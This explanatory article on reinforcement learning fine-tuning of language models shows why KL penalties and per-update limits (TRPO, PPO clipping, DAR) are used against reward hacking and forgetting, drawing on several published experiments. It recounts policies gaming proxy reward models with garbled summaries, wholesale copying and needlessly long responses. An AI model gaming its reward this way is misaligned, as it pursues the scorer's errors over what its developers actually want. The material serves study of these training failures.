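# Reward hacking and catastrophic forgetting as reasons to limit policy updates in reinforcement learning fine-tuning

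## The argument and the terms it uses

Reinforcement learning fine-tuning is a late stage in training many language models. The model writes responses to prompts, a scorer rates them, and an optimiser adjusts the model's weights to make the better-rated responses more likely. Developers use this method where good answers are easier to recognise than to write as examples. They often restrict how far the model may move during this stage, and they give two reasons: a model that moves far may exploit errors in the scorer, and it may lose abilities it had before. The restrictions include update limits, which bound the movement in one training step, and KL penalties, which grow with the model's total distance from a fixed starting point.

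### How scores change a model

A language model gives a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word) after the text so far. Multiplied together over a response $y$ to a prompt $x$, these probabilities give the probability of the whole response, $\pi(y\mid x)$. Reinforcement learning has a general word, policy, for a distribution over actions in a given situation. *RL-finetuning LLMs from on- and off-policy data with a single algorithm* (2025) sets out the usual way of applying it to text. The policy produces a response, a reward function $r(x,y)$ returns a number, and training seeks the policy with the highest expected reward over a collection of prompts $\mathcal{D}$:

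$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\; y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]$$

*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2024) uses one of the simplest rules for changing the weights. The policy writes a full response, and the scorer gives it a single number. The algorithm subtracts a baseline, a prediction of the policy's average score. The update then makes the response's tokens more probable if the response scored above the baseline and less probable if it scored below. This training is on-policy, meaning that the responses come from the current policy, so a response the policy never produces never gets a score.

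Before reinforcement learning, developers usually put the pretrained model through supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains it to imitate given responses. They commonly keep a frozen copy of the resulting model as the reference model and measure how far reinforcement learning moves the trained model from it.

The scorer comes in two main kinds. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict their choices. With $y_w$ for the preferred response and $y_l$ for the other, the reward model minimises

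$$-\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)\big],$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns a difference in scores into a probability. This loss rewards correct ordering of the pairs in the dataset. It puts no direct constraint on the scores of responses unlike any in the dataset, a gap that matters a good deal below. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program does the scoring, for instance by comparing a final answer with the known one. Lambert, in *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets*, describes RLHF and RLVR as the same loop with a different source of reward.

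The scorer's number is a proxy reward. The true reward is the quality the designers want, which they cannot measure directly at the scale of training. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), the true reward was how faithfully a summary conveyed a Reddit post to someone who could not read the post, as the researchers judged it. Paid labellers stood in for the researchers, and agreed with them on 77% of comparisons. The reward model then stood in for the labellers, but it often failed to reward improvements that shortened a summary. When people improved a summary by making it shorter, other people preferred the edited version 76.4% of the time, while the larger reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time. Training against such a scorer can therefore push a policy towards longer summaries.

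### Reward hacking and forgetting

Reward hacking means raising the proxy reward in ways that do not raise, or that lower, the true reward. Stiennon and colleagues gave examples from a policy that they had deliberately optimised too far against an early reward model. Its summary of a post about a landlord who had not repaired a broken fridge began "landlord stubbornly postponees gettin fridge repair despite tried reasonable compromise offer???" Its summary of a post about taking up gymnastics was in nearly the same style, with the same misspelt verb and the same closing plea for help. The researchers called these summaries low quality and full of idiosyncrasies, though they noted that the rough gist survived. The policy had learned a style that the reward model scored too highly and applied it to everything. Overoptimisation is the stage of training at which the proxy reward still rises while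 the true reward falls.

Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of earlier abilities through training on something new. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports a severe case from an experiment by Chu and colleagues (2025) on a navigation task. Before training, the model chose the right step 80.8% of the time when the task used relative directions such as left and right. Supervised fine-tuning on a version with absolute directions such as north and east reduced that accuracy to 1.3%, while reinforcement learning on the same task raised it to 91.8%. Forgetting also occurs in RLHF. Lambert recounts that the developers of InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model that learned from human feedback, mixed ordinary pretraining text into the reinforcement learning stage to repair losses on public language benchmarks.

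Forgetting is possible because a model uses the same weights for all its behaviour. When the optimiser computes an update from summaries, it changes weights that the model also uses for arithmetic, and the update doesn't account for any damage to arithmetic unless someone adds a term for it to the objective. If the policy were instead a table with a separate row of probabilities for each prompt, training on summaries would change only the rows for summarisation prompts.

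Stiennon and colleagues guarded against a related problem within a single training run. They used Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which trains a value function alongside the policy to predict the score a partly written response will eventually receive. They gave the value function its own network so that its updates would not partially destroy the pretrained policy early in training.

### KL divergence

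To restrict how far a policy moves, designers need a measure of distance between distributions. The usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For two distributions $P$ and $Q$ over the same outcomes,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_{y} P(y)\,\log\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}.$$

With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. The divergence is zero when the distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Swapping $P$ and $Q$ can change the result, so the divergence is not a true distance.

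Take a prompt with only two possible responses, A and B. The reference model gives each a probability of 0.5, and after training the policy gives A 0.9 and B 0.1. With the policy first, the divergence is $0.9\ln(0.9/0.5)+0.1\ln(0.1/0.5)=0.53-0.16=0.37$ nats. With the reference first, it is $0.5\ln(0.5/0.9)+0.5\ln(0.5/0.1)=-0.29+0.80=0.51$ nats. More extreme changes pull the two directions apart:

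| Reference model (A, B) | Policy (A, B) | Policy first | Reference first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 1, 0 | 0.69 | infinite |
| 0.999, 0.001 | 0.5, 0.5 | 2.76 | 0.69 |

The version with the policy first, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, is called reverse KL, and most KL penalties in RLHF use it. It is easy to estimate by sampling responses from the policy and subtracting the log-probability under the reference model from the log-probability under the policy. Starting to give a response that the reference model almost never gives adds a lot to the reverse KL, as the last row of the table shows, while dropping an old response adds little. For example, if the reference model gives some response one time in a hundred and the policy stops giving it, spreading the freed probability proportionally over the rest, the reverse KL is about 0.01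 nats.

Forward KL puts the reference or target distribution first, and it becomes large when the model gives very little probability to responses that are likely under that distribution. SFT minimises a forward KL whose target is the distribution of training responses, because this divergence equals the ordinary SFT loss plus a constant that does not depend on the model's weights.

A response's log-ratio is the sum of its tokens' log-ratios, so it can grow large in long responses. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, held their policies to 6 or 10 nats on 24-token continuations, or less than half a nat per token. The policy behind the fridge summary had a divergence of 250 nats. At that task's limit of 48 tokens, this is about 5 nats per token, so a typical token was well over a hundred times more likely under the policy than under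 the reference model.

### Two claims

The case for limiting movement joins two claims that are easy to run together.

The reward claim is that a reward model is accurate only near the responses it learned from, so a policy should stay near them. Ziegler and colleagues wrote that their KL term kept the policy from moving too far from "the range where r is valid", and Lee and colleagues describe reward models becoming stale as the policy's responses drift away from the reward model's training data. Errors far from that data would be a problem even if they were random, but training also selects for overestimates, because the responses that the reward model overrates most gain probability.

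The forgetting claim is that a policy keeps its old abilities if it stays near its old distribution, because those abilities consist in the probabilities it gives to different outputs. A model that could translate, for example, gave high probability to good translations when someone asked for them. The claim is certain when divergence is zero on every prompt, because the policy then behaves exactly as before. The open question is how close the policy must stay, and on which prompts. A penalty that developers compute on summarisation prompts does not measure how far the policy has moved on translation prompts.

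Either claim can be true when the other is false or irrelevant. If the scorer is a program that checks answers without error, the reward claim gives no reason to keep the policy close to its starting point, but training may still overwrite old abilities. Real checkers do make errors, though Lambert judges verifiable rewards much less prone to overoptimisation than reward models. If a company wants a model only for summarising, it doesn't matter if the model forgets how to translate, so only the reward claim applies.

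The two claims can also justify different anchors. Under the reward claim, the policy should stay near the reward model's training data, which need not coincide with the reference model. Ziegler and colleagues tried collecting new human comparisons of the current policy's responses throughout training and refitting the reward model to them. They found this important for summarisation but unnecessary for simpler style tasks. Where this works, the reward model's scores stay accurate as the policy changes, so the reward claim is no longer a reason to stay near the starting model in particular, though the forgetting claim still is.

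An accident in the same project separated the two in practice. A coding error reversed the signs of both the reward and the KL penalty. Together, the reversals meant that the penalty still kept the policy close to the reference model while the policy pursued the opposite of what labellers wanted. Labellers had been told to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, so the policy soon wrote only that, in natural language, whatever the prompt. Closeness to the reference model had preserved fluency but had not protected the true reward. The accident shows that fluent output is poor evidence of a sound reward. It does not refute the reward claim, since the reversed reward was wrong everywhere, including near the starting policy.

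### Early history

Both claims predate large language models. The experiments that established them used systems far smaller than current ones and are best read as history. Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016), in *Sequence Tutor*, drew on KL control, a branch of control theory in which an agent maximises reward while being penalised for deviating from a prior policy. They trained a small recurrent network on 30,000 songs to predict the next note, kept a frozen copy as the prior, and applied reinforcement learning with rewards for obeying rules of melody. They justified the penalty on both grounds, writing that hand-written rewards often "cannot be fully trusted" and that ordinary reinforcement learning overwrites the original policy.

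In their experiments, 63.3% of the original network's notes were in excessively repeated runs, and every version with KL control cut this to almost nothing. A comparison model trained on the melody rules alone ended up playing notes to which the original network gave an average log-probability of −3.65. Random choice among the 38 available actions would score about the same, so the model had kept little of what the original network learned from real songs. The models with KL control stayed closer to the songs.

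In a further experiment on designing drug-like molecules, the researchers noticed that the model could exploit the reward by writing long strings of carbon atoms, so they added penalties to the reward. The trained model still favoured simple, carbon-heavy molecules, partly because carbon was already very likely under the original network. Keeping the model close to that network therefore did not protect against this bias.

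Ziegler and colleagues applied the method to a pretrained language model, a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, and replaced hand-written rules with a reward model. When they trained for positive sentiment without the KL penalty, the output became strings of repeated words. With the penalty, continuations stayed coherent. In summarization, the policies trained by reinforcement learning alone copied whole sentences from the source even with the penalty, 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% on news articles. The penalty did little to discourage this because the original model already copied some of the time. The researchers suspected that labellers were checking for copying as a quick test of accuracy.

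Stiennon and colleagues scaled the approach up to 6.7 billion parameters and took more care over their labels. People preferred the summaries of their 1.3-billion-parameter policy to the human-written references 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times its size that had only supervised training. The researchers said the KL term encouraged variety in the responses and kept the policy near responses like those in the reward model's training data. They did not list preserving old abilities as a reason for using it. That reason was more prominent two years later, when the full title of *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models* (2022) included "no Catastrophic Forgetting".

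## Limits on each update and penalties on total distance

A reinforcement learning run alternates between collecting a batch of scored responses and learning from it. After the first change to the weights, the batch is slightly out of date, because the new policy would have written somewhat different responses. Update limits address this by restricting how far the policy moves from the one that wrote the current batch, which changes as training proceeds. A KL penalty is based on distance from the reference model, which stays fixed for the whole run. The two restrictions are easy to confuse because both can involve a KL divergence and many runs use both.

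### Update limits

Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, set out the theory behind most update limits and a method based on it, TRPO. In their setting an agent in a state $s$ takes an action $a$. For a language model, the state is the prompt plus the text so far, and the action is the next token. The advantage $A_{\mathrm{old}}(s,a)$ is how much better that action turns out than the old policy's average from the same state. The researchers wanted to predict the expected reward $J(\pi)$ of a new policy using data from the old one, and they used a stand-in called the surrogate:

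$$L_{\mathrm{old}}(\pi)=J(\pi_{\mathrm{old}})+\sum_s \rho_{\mathrm{old}}(s)\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\,A_{\mathrm{old}}(s,a)$$

Here $\rho_{\mathrm{old}}(s)$ is how often the old policy visits state $s$. The action probabilities come from the new policy, but the states and advantages come from the old one. If the new policy starts its summaries differently, it will reach states that the old policy rarely visited, and the surrogate does not account for this.

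At the old policy, the surrogate and the true objective have the same value and the same slope, so a small enough step that improves one also improves the other. The slope alone does not say how small the step has to be. Schulman and colleagues answered that with a bound:

$$J(\pi)\;\ge\;L_{\mathrm{old}}(\pi)-C\,\max_s D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid s)\big),\qquad C=\frac{4\gamma A_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

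$A_{\max}$ is the largest absolute value of the advantage, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The two sides are equal when the new policy is the same as the old one, so any policy that raises the right-hand side above that value must have a higher expected reward than the old policy.

The bound is too cautious to use directly. With $\gamma=0.99$ and $A_{\max}=1$, $C$ is 39,600, so a step of 0.005 nats would incur a charge of 198, while the surrogate could never rise by more than 100. TRPO therefore drops the charge and sets a ceiling $\delta$ on the divergence, averaged over the states that the old policy visits:

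$$\max_\pi\; L_{\mathrm{old}}(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{s\sim\rho_{\mathrm{old}}}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid s))\big]\le\delta$$

This version no longer guarantees improvement at every step. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) later proved the weaker guarantee that a step of this type can reduce performance by at most an amount that depends on $\delta$. *Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization* (2026) restates this bound for language models trained with RLVR, with prompts in place of states and whole responses in place of actions, and notes that it holds for either direction of the KL divergence.

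Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, looked for a simpler method with the same benefits, and the result was PPO. They also wanted to make several passes over each batch. With the ordinary objective, they found, this often led to "destructively large policy updates". PPO starts from the ratio between the new and old probabilities of each action in the batch:

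$$w_t(\theta)=\frac{\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(a_t\mid s_t)}$$

The ratio is 1 before the first change to the weights. Multiplying it by the estimated advantage $\hat A_t$ and averaging gives a surrogate much like TRPO's. PPO then maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_t\Big[\min\big(w_t\hat A_t,\;\mathrm{clip}(w_t,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,\hat A_t\big)\Big]$$

where the clip function replaces any ratio below $1-\epsilon$ or above $1+\epsilon$ with the nearer end of that range. A common choice is $\epsilon=0.2$. Four cases cover what can happen once a ratio has left the range:

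| Advantage | Ratio | Unclipped term | Clipped term | Smaller of the two | Effect on the token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.2 | no further push |
| +1 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.7 | push up |
| −1 | 0.7 | −0.7 | −0.8 | −0.8 | no further push |
| −1 | 1.3 | −1.3 | −1.2 | −1.3 | push down |

In the first row, a good token has already become 30% more likely. The clipped term is constant there, so its gradient is zero and the token is not reinforced further on this batch. In the second row, a good token has wrongly become less likely, and the gradient stays nonzero to raise its probability again. The last two rows show the same pattern for bad tokens, with the directions reversed.

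*Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) describes clipping as removing the incentive to push the ratio out of the range, which only approximates a real constraint. Tokens share weights, so the gradient from other tokens can still push a ratio past 1.2. Clipping also has no effect on the first gradient step of a batch, when every ratio is 1. The same ratio can also reflect very different changes in the policy. Raising a token's probability from 0.5 to 0.6 produces a KL divergence of about 0.02 nats if the other tokens shrink in proportion, while raising it from 0.001 to 0.0012 produces about 0.00002. Newer methods such as DPPO, which Lambert covers in his lecture on regularisation, limit a direct estimate of the divergence instead of the ratio.

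Schulman and colleagues tested clipping on seven simulated robotics tasks with small networks, and scaled the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. Clipping at 0.2 averaged 0.82, while a penalty on divergence from the old policy averaged at most 0.74. With no restriction, the average was −0.39, because on one task training left the policy much worse than random.

These experiments provide little evidence about reward hacking or forgetting, because the simulator's reward was the quantity the researchers wanted to maximise, and the policies began at random, with no earlier abilities to lose. The original purpose of update limits was to keep each step within the range where slightly old data still gives a good estimate of which actions are better.

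### The KL penalty

The penalised objective subtracts the divergence from the reference model, multiplied by a coefficient $\beta$:

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal D,\;y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal D}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x))\big]$$

Implementations estimate the divergence from the policy's own responses, one token at a time. Token $y_i$ adds the following amount to the reward:

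$$-\beta\,\log\frac{\pi(y_i\mid x,y_{<i})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_i\mid x,y_{<i})}$$

Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1. A token with a probability of 0.6 under the policy and 0.3 under the reference lowers the reward by $0.1\ln 2$, or about 0.07. A token with a probability of 0.2 under the policy and 0.4 under the reference raises it by the same amount. The total penalty for one response can therefore be negative, although the true divergence is never negative. The estimate is correct when averaged over many responses, because the policy more often picks the tokens it has made more likely.

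Ziegler and colleagues trained on this modified reward with PPO, so their runs had both restrictions. Clipping compared the policy with the one that generated the current batch, while the penalty compared it with the original model. The penalty kept the policy where the reward model was valid. It was also part of the task definition, because the researchers asked labellers to judge only the style of a continuation and relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic.

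Choosing $\beta$ was awkward. Runs with the same $\beta$ but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different distances from the original model, which made them hard to compare. In some experiments Ziegler and colleagues therefore chose a target distance and let a controller adjust $\beta$ during training:

$$e_t=\mathrm{clip}\!\left(\frac{\mathrm{KL}(\pi_t,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})-\mathrm{KL}_{\mathrm{target}}}{\mathrm{KL}_{\mathrm{target}}},\,-0.2,\,0.2\right),\qquad \beta_{t+1}=\beta_t\,(1+0.1\,e_t)$$

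If the target is 6 nats and the policy has reached 9, the relative error is 0.5. The clip cuts it to 0.2, and $\beta$ rises by 2%. $\beta$ falls when the divergence is below the target. At 2% a time, doubling $\beta$ takes 35 updates, and a run on the style tasks had about 1,950 batches. The controller therefore adjusts the total distance slowly, and the policy can overshoot the target. The 2017 PPO paper also has an adaptive KL penalty, which halves or doubles its coefficient, but that penalty limits each update, because it measures the divergence from the policy just before the update.

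Later experience with controllers was mixed. *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment* (2023) compared PPO with and without one. PPO reached a higher reward without the controller, but at a much larger divergence. With the controller, the reward began to fall partway through the run, because the policy had already moved far and the penalty came to outweigh the reward. The scores came from the reward model, so the higher reward is not evidence of better text. *Dynamic Multi-Reward Weighting for Multi-Style Controllable Generation* (2024) used a controller and still discarded every run that ended above a divergence of 20, since in the researchers' experience large values went with repetitive reward hacking. Lambert reports that practitioners have returned to a small fixed $\beta$, or in many RLVR recipes to no KL penalty.

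### The best policy under a KL penalty

The penalised objective has an exact solution, which makes it possible to see what $\beta$ does. Take one prompt and leave it out of the notation. The objective is

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y)-\beta\sum_y\pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}$$

Now define a new distribution by multiplying each reference probability by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and dividing by a constant $Z$ so that the results sum to 1:

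$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta},\qquad Z=\sum_y\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives $r(y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}+\beta\log Z$. When this replaces $r(y)$ in the objective, the reference probabilities cancel and leave

$$\beta\log Z-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

The first term does not depend on the policy. The divergence in the second term is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best policy is $\pi^*$. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) interprets $\pi^*$ as an updated belief, with the reference model as the prior and the reward as the evidence.

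The exponential can quickly outweigh the reference model's probability for a response. For example, suppose the reference model gives the nonsense response C 1% of the time, and the reward model badly overrates it.

| | A | B | C | Divergence from reference (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy reward | 0 | 1 | 3 | |
| Reference model | 0.70 | 0.29 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Best policy, $\beta=1$ | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.12 | 0.30 |
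| Best policy, $\beta=0.5$ | 0.10 | 0.31 | 0.59 | 2.21 |
| Best policy, $\beta=0.25$ | 0.0004 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 4.51 |

C overtakes A once its extra reward exceeds $\beta\ln(0.70/0.01)$, or about $4.25\beta$. The penalty can therefore limit an exploit that is rare enough under the reference model, provided the overrating is modest compared with $\beta$. It does not distinguish an overrated response from one that deserves its score. A response with zero probability under the reference model keeps zero probability. If all responses to a prompt get the same reward, the best policy on that prompt is the reference model.

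In practice, $\beta$ can be small. Ziegler and colleagues used 0.03 for summarising Reddit posts, with rewards scaled to a standard deviation of 1 under the original model. At the exact optimum, one extra standard deviation of reward would multiply a response's odds by $e^{1/0.03}$, or about $3\times10^{14}$. Training usually stops well before a policy reaches that optimum. In a sentiment task with a known reward function, the same researchers estimated the optimum by drawing many continuations from the original model and reweighting them. Their policies fell well short of it after two million continuations, and longer training closed most of the gap. The final distance thus depends on the length of training as well as on $\beta$, and a policy may end close to the reference model only because training stopped early.

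Korbak and colleagues point out that a penalty also lets the best policy keep some of the reference model's variety, a benefit separate from limiting reward hacking and forgetting. Without a penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring response, or spreads it over several that tie. This would happen even if the reward were perfect, and they argue that nobody would want a language model that produces only its single best output.

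### Small steps can add up to a large distance

A policy can end up far from its start even if every update is small. For example, a policy might sample a number from a normal distribution with a variance of 1, and training might move only the mean. The KL divergence between two such distributions is half the squared distance between their means, so an update that moves the mean by 0.1 gives a KL divergence of $0.1^2/2=0.005$ nats between the old and new policies.

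After 100 updates in the same direction, the mean has moved by 10, and the divergence from the start is $10^2/2=50$ nats. If each update goes in an independent random direction, most of the movement cancels. The average squared distance is then $100\times0.1^2=1$, and the average divergence is 0.5 nats. A limit of 0.005 nats per update allows both runs, although the final divergence is on average a hundred times larger in the first than in the second.

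The difference matters for reward hacking because reward errors tend to be systematic. If a reward model overrates long summaries, every batch pushes the policy towards longer summaries, and those pushes add up as in the first run. Sampling noise changes direction from batch to batch and mostly cancels. Real runs mix the two, so only measurement can show how fast the distance grows. A per-update limit strict enough to guarantee a small total would be useless. To keep the bell-curve policy within 10 nats over 1,950 updates, whatever their directions, each update could move the policy by at most 0.0000026 nats. In the 2017 PPO experiments, the first update on a hopping task moved it by about 0.02 nats.

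The formula for the best policy leads to the same conclusion. Abdolmaleki, Springenberg and colleagues (2018), in *Maximum a Posteriori Policy Optimisation*, developed a method in which each update aims at a distribution of that form, but with the current policy in place of a fixed reference:

$$q_i(a\mid s)\;\propto\;\pi_i(a\mid s)\,\exp\!\big(Q_i(s,a)/\eta\big)$$

$Q_i$ is the expected future reward after an action, and the method chooses $\eta$ so that the update stays within a set divergence from the current policy. If the method is applied to single responses with fixed rewards, $\eta$ stays constant, and the policy always matches its target exactly, then each update multiplies each probability by $\exp(r/\eta)$, and $k$ updates multiply it by $\exp(kr/\eta)$. The resulting policy is the best one under a KL penalty with $\beta=\eta/k$. Four updates with $\eta=1$ produce the last row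 of the table above, where the nonsense response has a probability of 0.99. As the updates continue, the effective penalty on total distance shrinks towards zero.

A small total distance does not imply small steps either. If the reference bell curve has its mean at 0, a policy whose mean jumps from +1 to −1 is 0.5 nats from the reference before and after the jump, but the old and new policies are 2 nats apart. A KL penalty alone would permit this jump, even though advantage estimates from the old position could be badly wrong at the new one.

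### What each restriction could prevent

An update limit can prevent the sudden damage caused by changing the policy too much on the basis of old data. This includes some forgetting, since one badly estimated update could overwrite the model's existing abilities. The limit cannot stop gradual forgetting over many sound updates, and it gives no lasting protection against reward hacking. If the proxy reward favours an exploit, a policy that increases that reward in small, reliable steps will still learn the exploit. The limit only delays this, which is useful if developers test the policy during training and stop in time.

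In principle, a KL penalty could reduce both reward hacking and forgetting. It limits reward hacking to the extent that exploits are unlikely under the reference model. It directly protects against forgetting only on the prompts used to compute it. Even on those prompts, a model could lose its ability to answer in some rare style, because reverse KL rises only slightly when the model drops an uncommon response.

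### Combining both in one objective

He, Qu and colleagues put both restrictions into one formula in *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (ICLR 2026). They argue that ordinary PPO-based RLHF confines the policy to the overlap between a region around the starting model $\pi_0$ and a region around the current policy $\pi_t$, and that this overlap shrinks as the two move apart. The argument works better for one update than for a whole run, because the region around $\pi_t$ moves with the policy. Over many updates, that region doesn't limit where the policy can end up, and the lasting restriction comes from the pull towards $\pi_0$.

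Their objective divides a single penalty between the two anchors:

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}\big[A(x,y)\big]-\beta\Big(\alpha\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)+(1-\alpha)\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_t)\Big)$$

The derivation above carries over, with a blend of the two models as the reference:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_0(y\mid x)^{\alpha}\,\pi_t(y\mid x)^{1-\alpha}\,\exp\!\big(A(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

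Setting $\alpha=1$ leaves only the penalty on total distance, and $\alpha=0$ leaves only the restriction on each update. For values in between, we again assume a fixed reward and a policy that matches every target exactly. Each update multiplies the exponent of the accumulated reward factor by $1-\alpha$ and then adds $r/\beta$. The exponent converges to $r/(\alpha\beta)$, so training settles at the best policy for an ordinary KL penalty with coefficient $\alpha\beta$. With $\alpha=0$, each update adds another $r/\beta$ without shrinking the existing exponent, so the total has no limit.

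He and colleagues turned this into an algorithm called DAR. The policy writes four responses to each prompt, and the algorithm subtracts the average score from each response's score and rescales the result to get $A$. It then trains the policy to imitate its own responses, weighting each by $(\pi_0/\pi_t)^\alpha\exp(A/\beta)$, capped at 20. The uncapped formula describes the algorithm only loosely. In the main experiments $\beta$ was 0.05, so when $\pi_t$ equals $\pi_0$, a response reaches the cap at only 0.15 standard deviations above average.

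The main experiments started from Qwen2-7B, a 7-billion-parameter open model, after supervised fine-tuning on each task. A larger model in the same family scored responses during training, and GPT-4-Turbo judged how often the trained policy beat the fine-tuned model it started from. RLOO and GRPO are simpler methods related to PPO that replace the value function with the average score of several responses.

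| Method | Reddit summaries | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Mean win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 72.9% | 80.6% | 82.9% | 78.8% |
| RLOO | 77.6% | 88.0% | 85.0% | 83.5% |
| GRPO | 83.0% | 86.9% | 85.5% | 85.2% |
| DAR | 98.3% | 93.2% | 85.8% | 92.4% |

DAR has a large advantage on summaries, but its advantage on harmlessness is within the margin of error. In a second set of runs, with a newer base model and GPT-5.1 as the judge, DAR averaged 83% and the best alternative averaged 77%. The gains were smaller with a reward model trained on human preferences. On MT-Bench, a conversation test scored out of 10, the starting model scored 8.33, GRPO 8.43 and DAR 8.54.

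It is less clear that the gains come from combining the two restrictions. The closest test added both penalties to PPO. On helpfulness, standard PPO beat the starting model 80.9% of the time, and the version with both penalties plus clipping did so 90.4% of the time. But standard PPO had a coefficient of 0.03 on distance from the starting model, while the combined version had $0.9\times0.01=0.009$. The combined version also had three times the learning rate and made one pass over each batch instead of four. The weaker penalty on distance from the starting model, or one of the other changes, could explain some of the difference. He and colleagues also plot reward against divergence and find that DAR gets more reward at lower divergence. For DAR, however, the plotted divergence is the blended one, and with $\alpha=0.1$ only a tenth of the weight falls on distance from the starting model, so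 the plots do not show that DAR stays closer to that model.

The direction of the update term also affected training, although the TRPO guarantee holds for both directions. When He and colleagues put the current policy first, as TRPO does, learning was steadier but the final reward was lower.

Their most useful result for the reward claim comes from the helpfulness task, where they lowered $\alpha$ in steps. As $\alpha$ fell, the reward rose and the responses grew longer. At $\alpha=0$, with only the restriction on each update left, the policy wrote needlessly long responses, and 8% of them lacked the token that ends a response. The researchers call this reward hacking. It is the result we would expect if many limited updates add up to a large change, though it comes from one task with a language model as the scorer.

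The paper offers almost no evidence on forgetting. He and colleagues list preserving prior knowledge as one of the two purposes of the KL penalty, but they did not separately test abilities that the model had before training. MT-Bench's eight categories include mathematics and coding, but they report only the overall score, which can rise even if the score in one category falls.

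## How the true reward falls as a policy moves away from its start

If a reward model is accurate only near the responses it learned from, the true reward should rise for a while as training moves the policy away from its start, and then fall. Plotting that curve takes a very large number of judgements, because someone has to score the policy's responses at many distances. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large reward model in place of human judges. Their models belong to the GPT-3 generation and their numbers are now out of date, but later researchers still use their set-up and the curves they fitted.

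### A reward model in place of people

Gao and colleagues took a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project, which they called the gold model, and defined its score as the true reward. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, each pair to the same prompt, always marking the response with the higher gold score as preferred. They kept 10% of these synthetic comparisons for testing and used the rest to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. The policies, mostly with 1.2 billion parameters, had already undergone supervised fine-tuning on human demonstrations. Optimisation used only the proxy's score, but the researchers could check the gold score at any point. They shifted all scores so that the starting policy averaged zero.

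Gao and colleagues raised the proxy reward either with PPO, in most runs without a KL penalty, or with best-of-n sampling, which draws $n$ responses from the starting model and returns the one with the highest proxy score. Best-of-n doesn't change the model's weights, but the selected responses follow a different distribution from the starting model's. They calculated the KL divergence between the two distributions as $\log n-(n-1)/n$, which is about 5.9 nats for $n=1{,}000$ and 10 nats for $n=60{,}000$.

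In one example, a proxy with 12 million parameters selected answers to the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The best of 10 answers was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was about a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. The best of 30,000 was about potholes, with a gold score of 0.55. Gao and colleagues warn that single questions are noisy and that the clean trend appears only in averages. The pothole answer also shows a weakness of the method, since the gold model scored it above the sponge and most people would not.

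### Two fitted laws

For small movements, KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the distance moved, as in the earlier example with bell curves. Gao and colleagues therefore plotted rewards against its square root, $d=\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})}$. The gold reward followed one curve under best-of-n and another under reinforcement learning:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\mathrm{RL}}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

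In both laws, $\alpha$ sets how fast the true reward rises as the policy moves, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the proxy's errors reduce it. Both coefficients differ between the two methods, and this $\beta$ is unrelated to the coefficient of a KL penalty.

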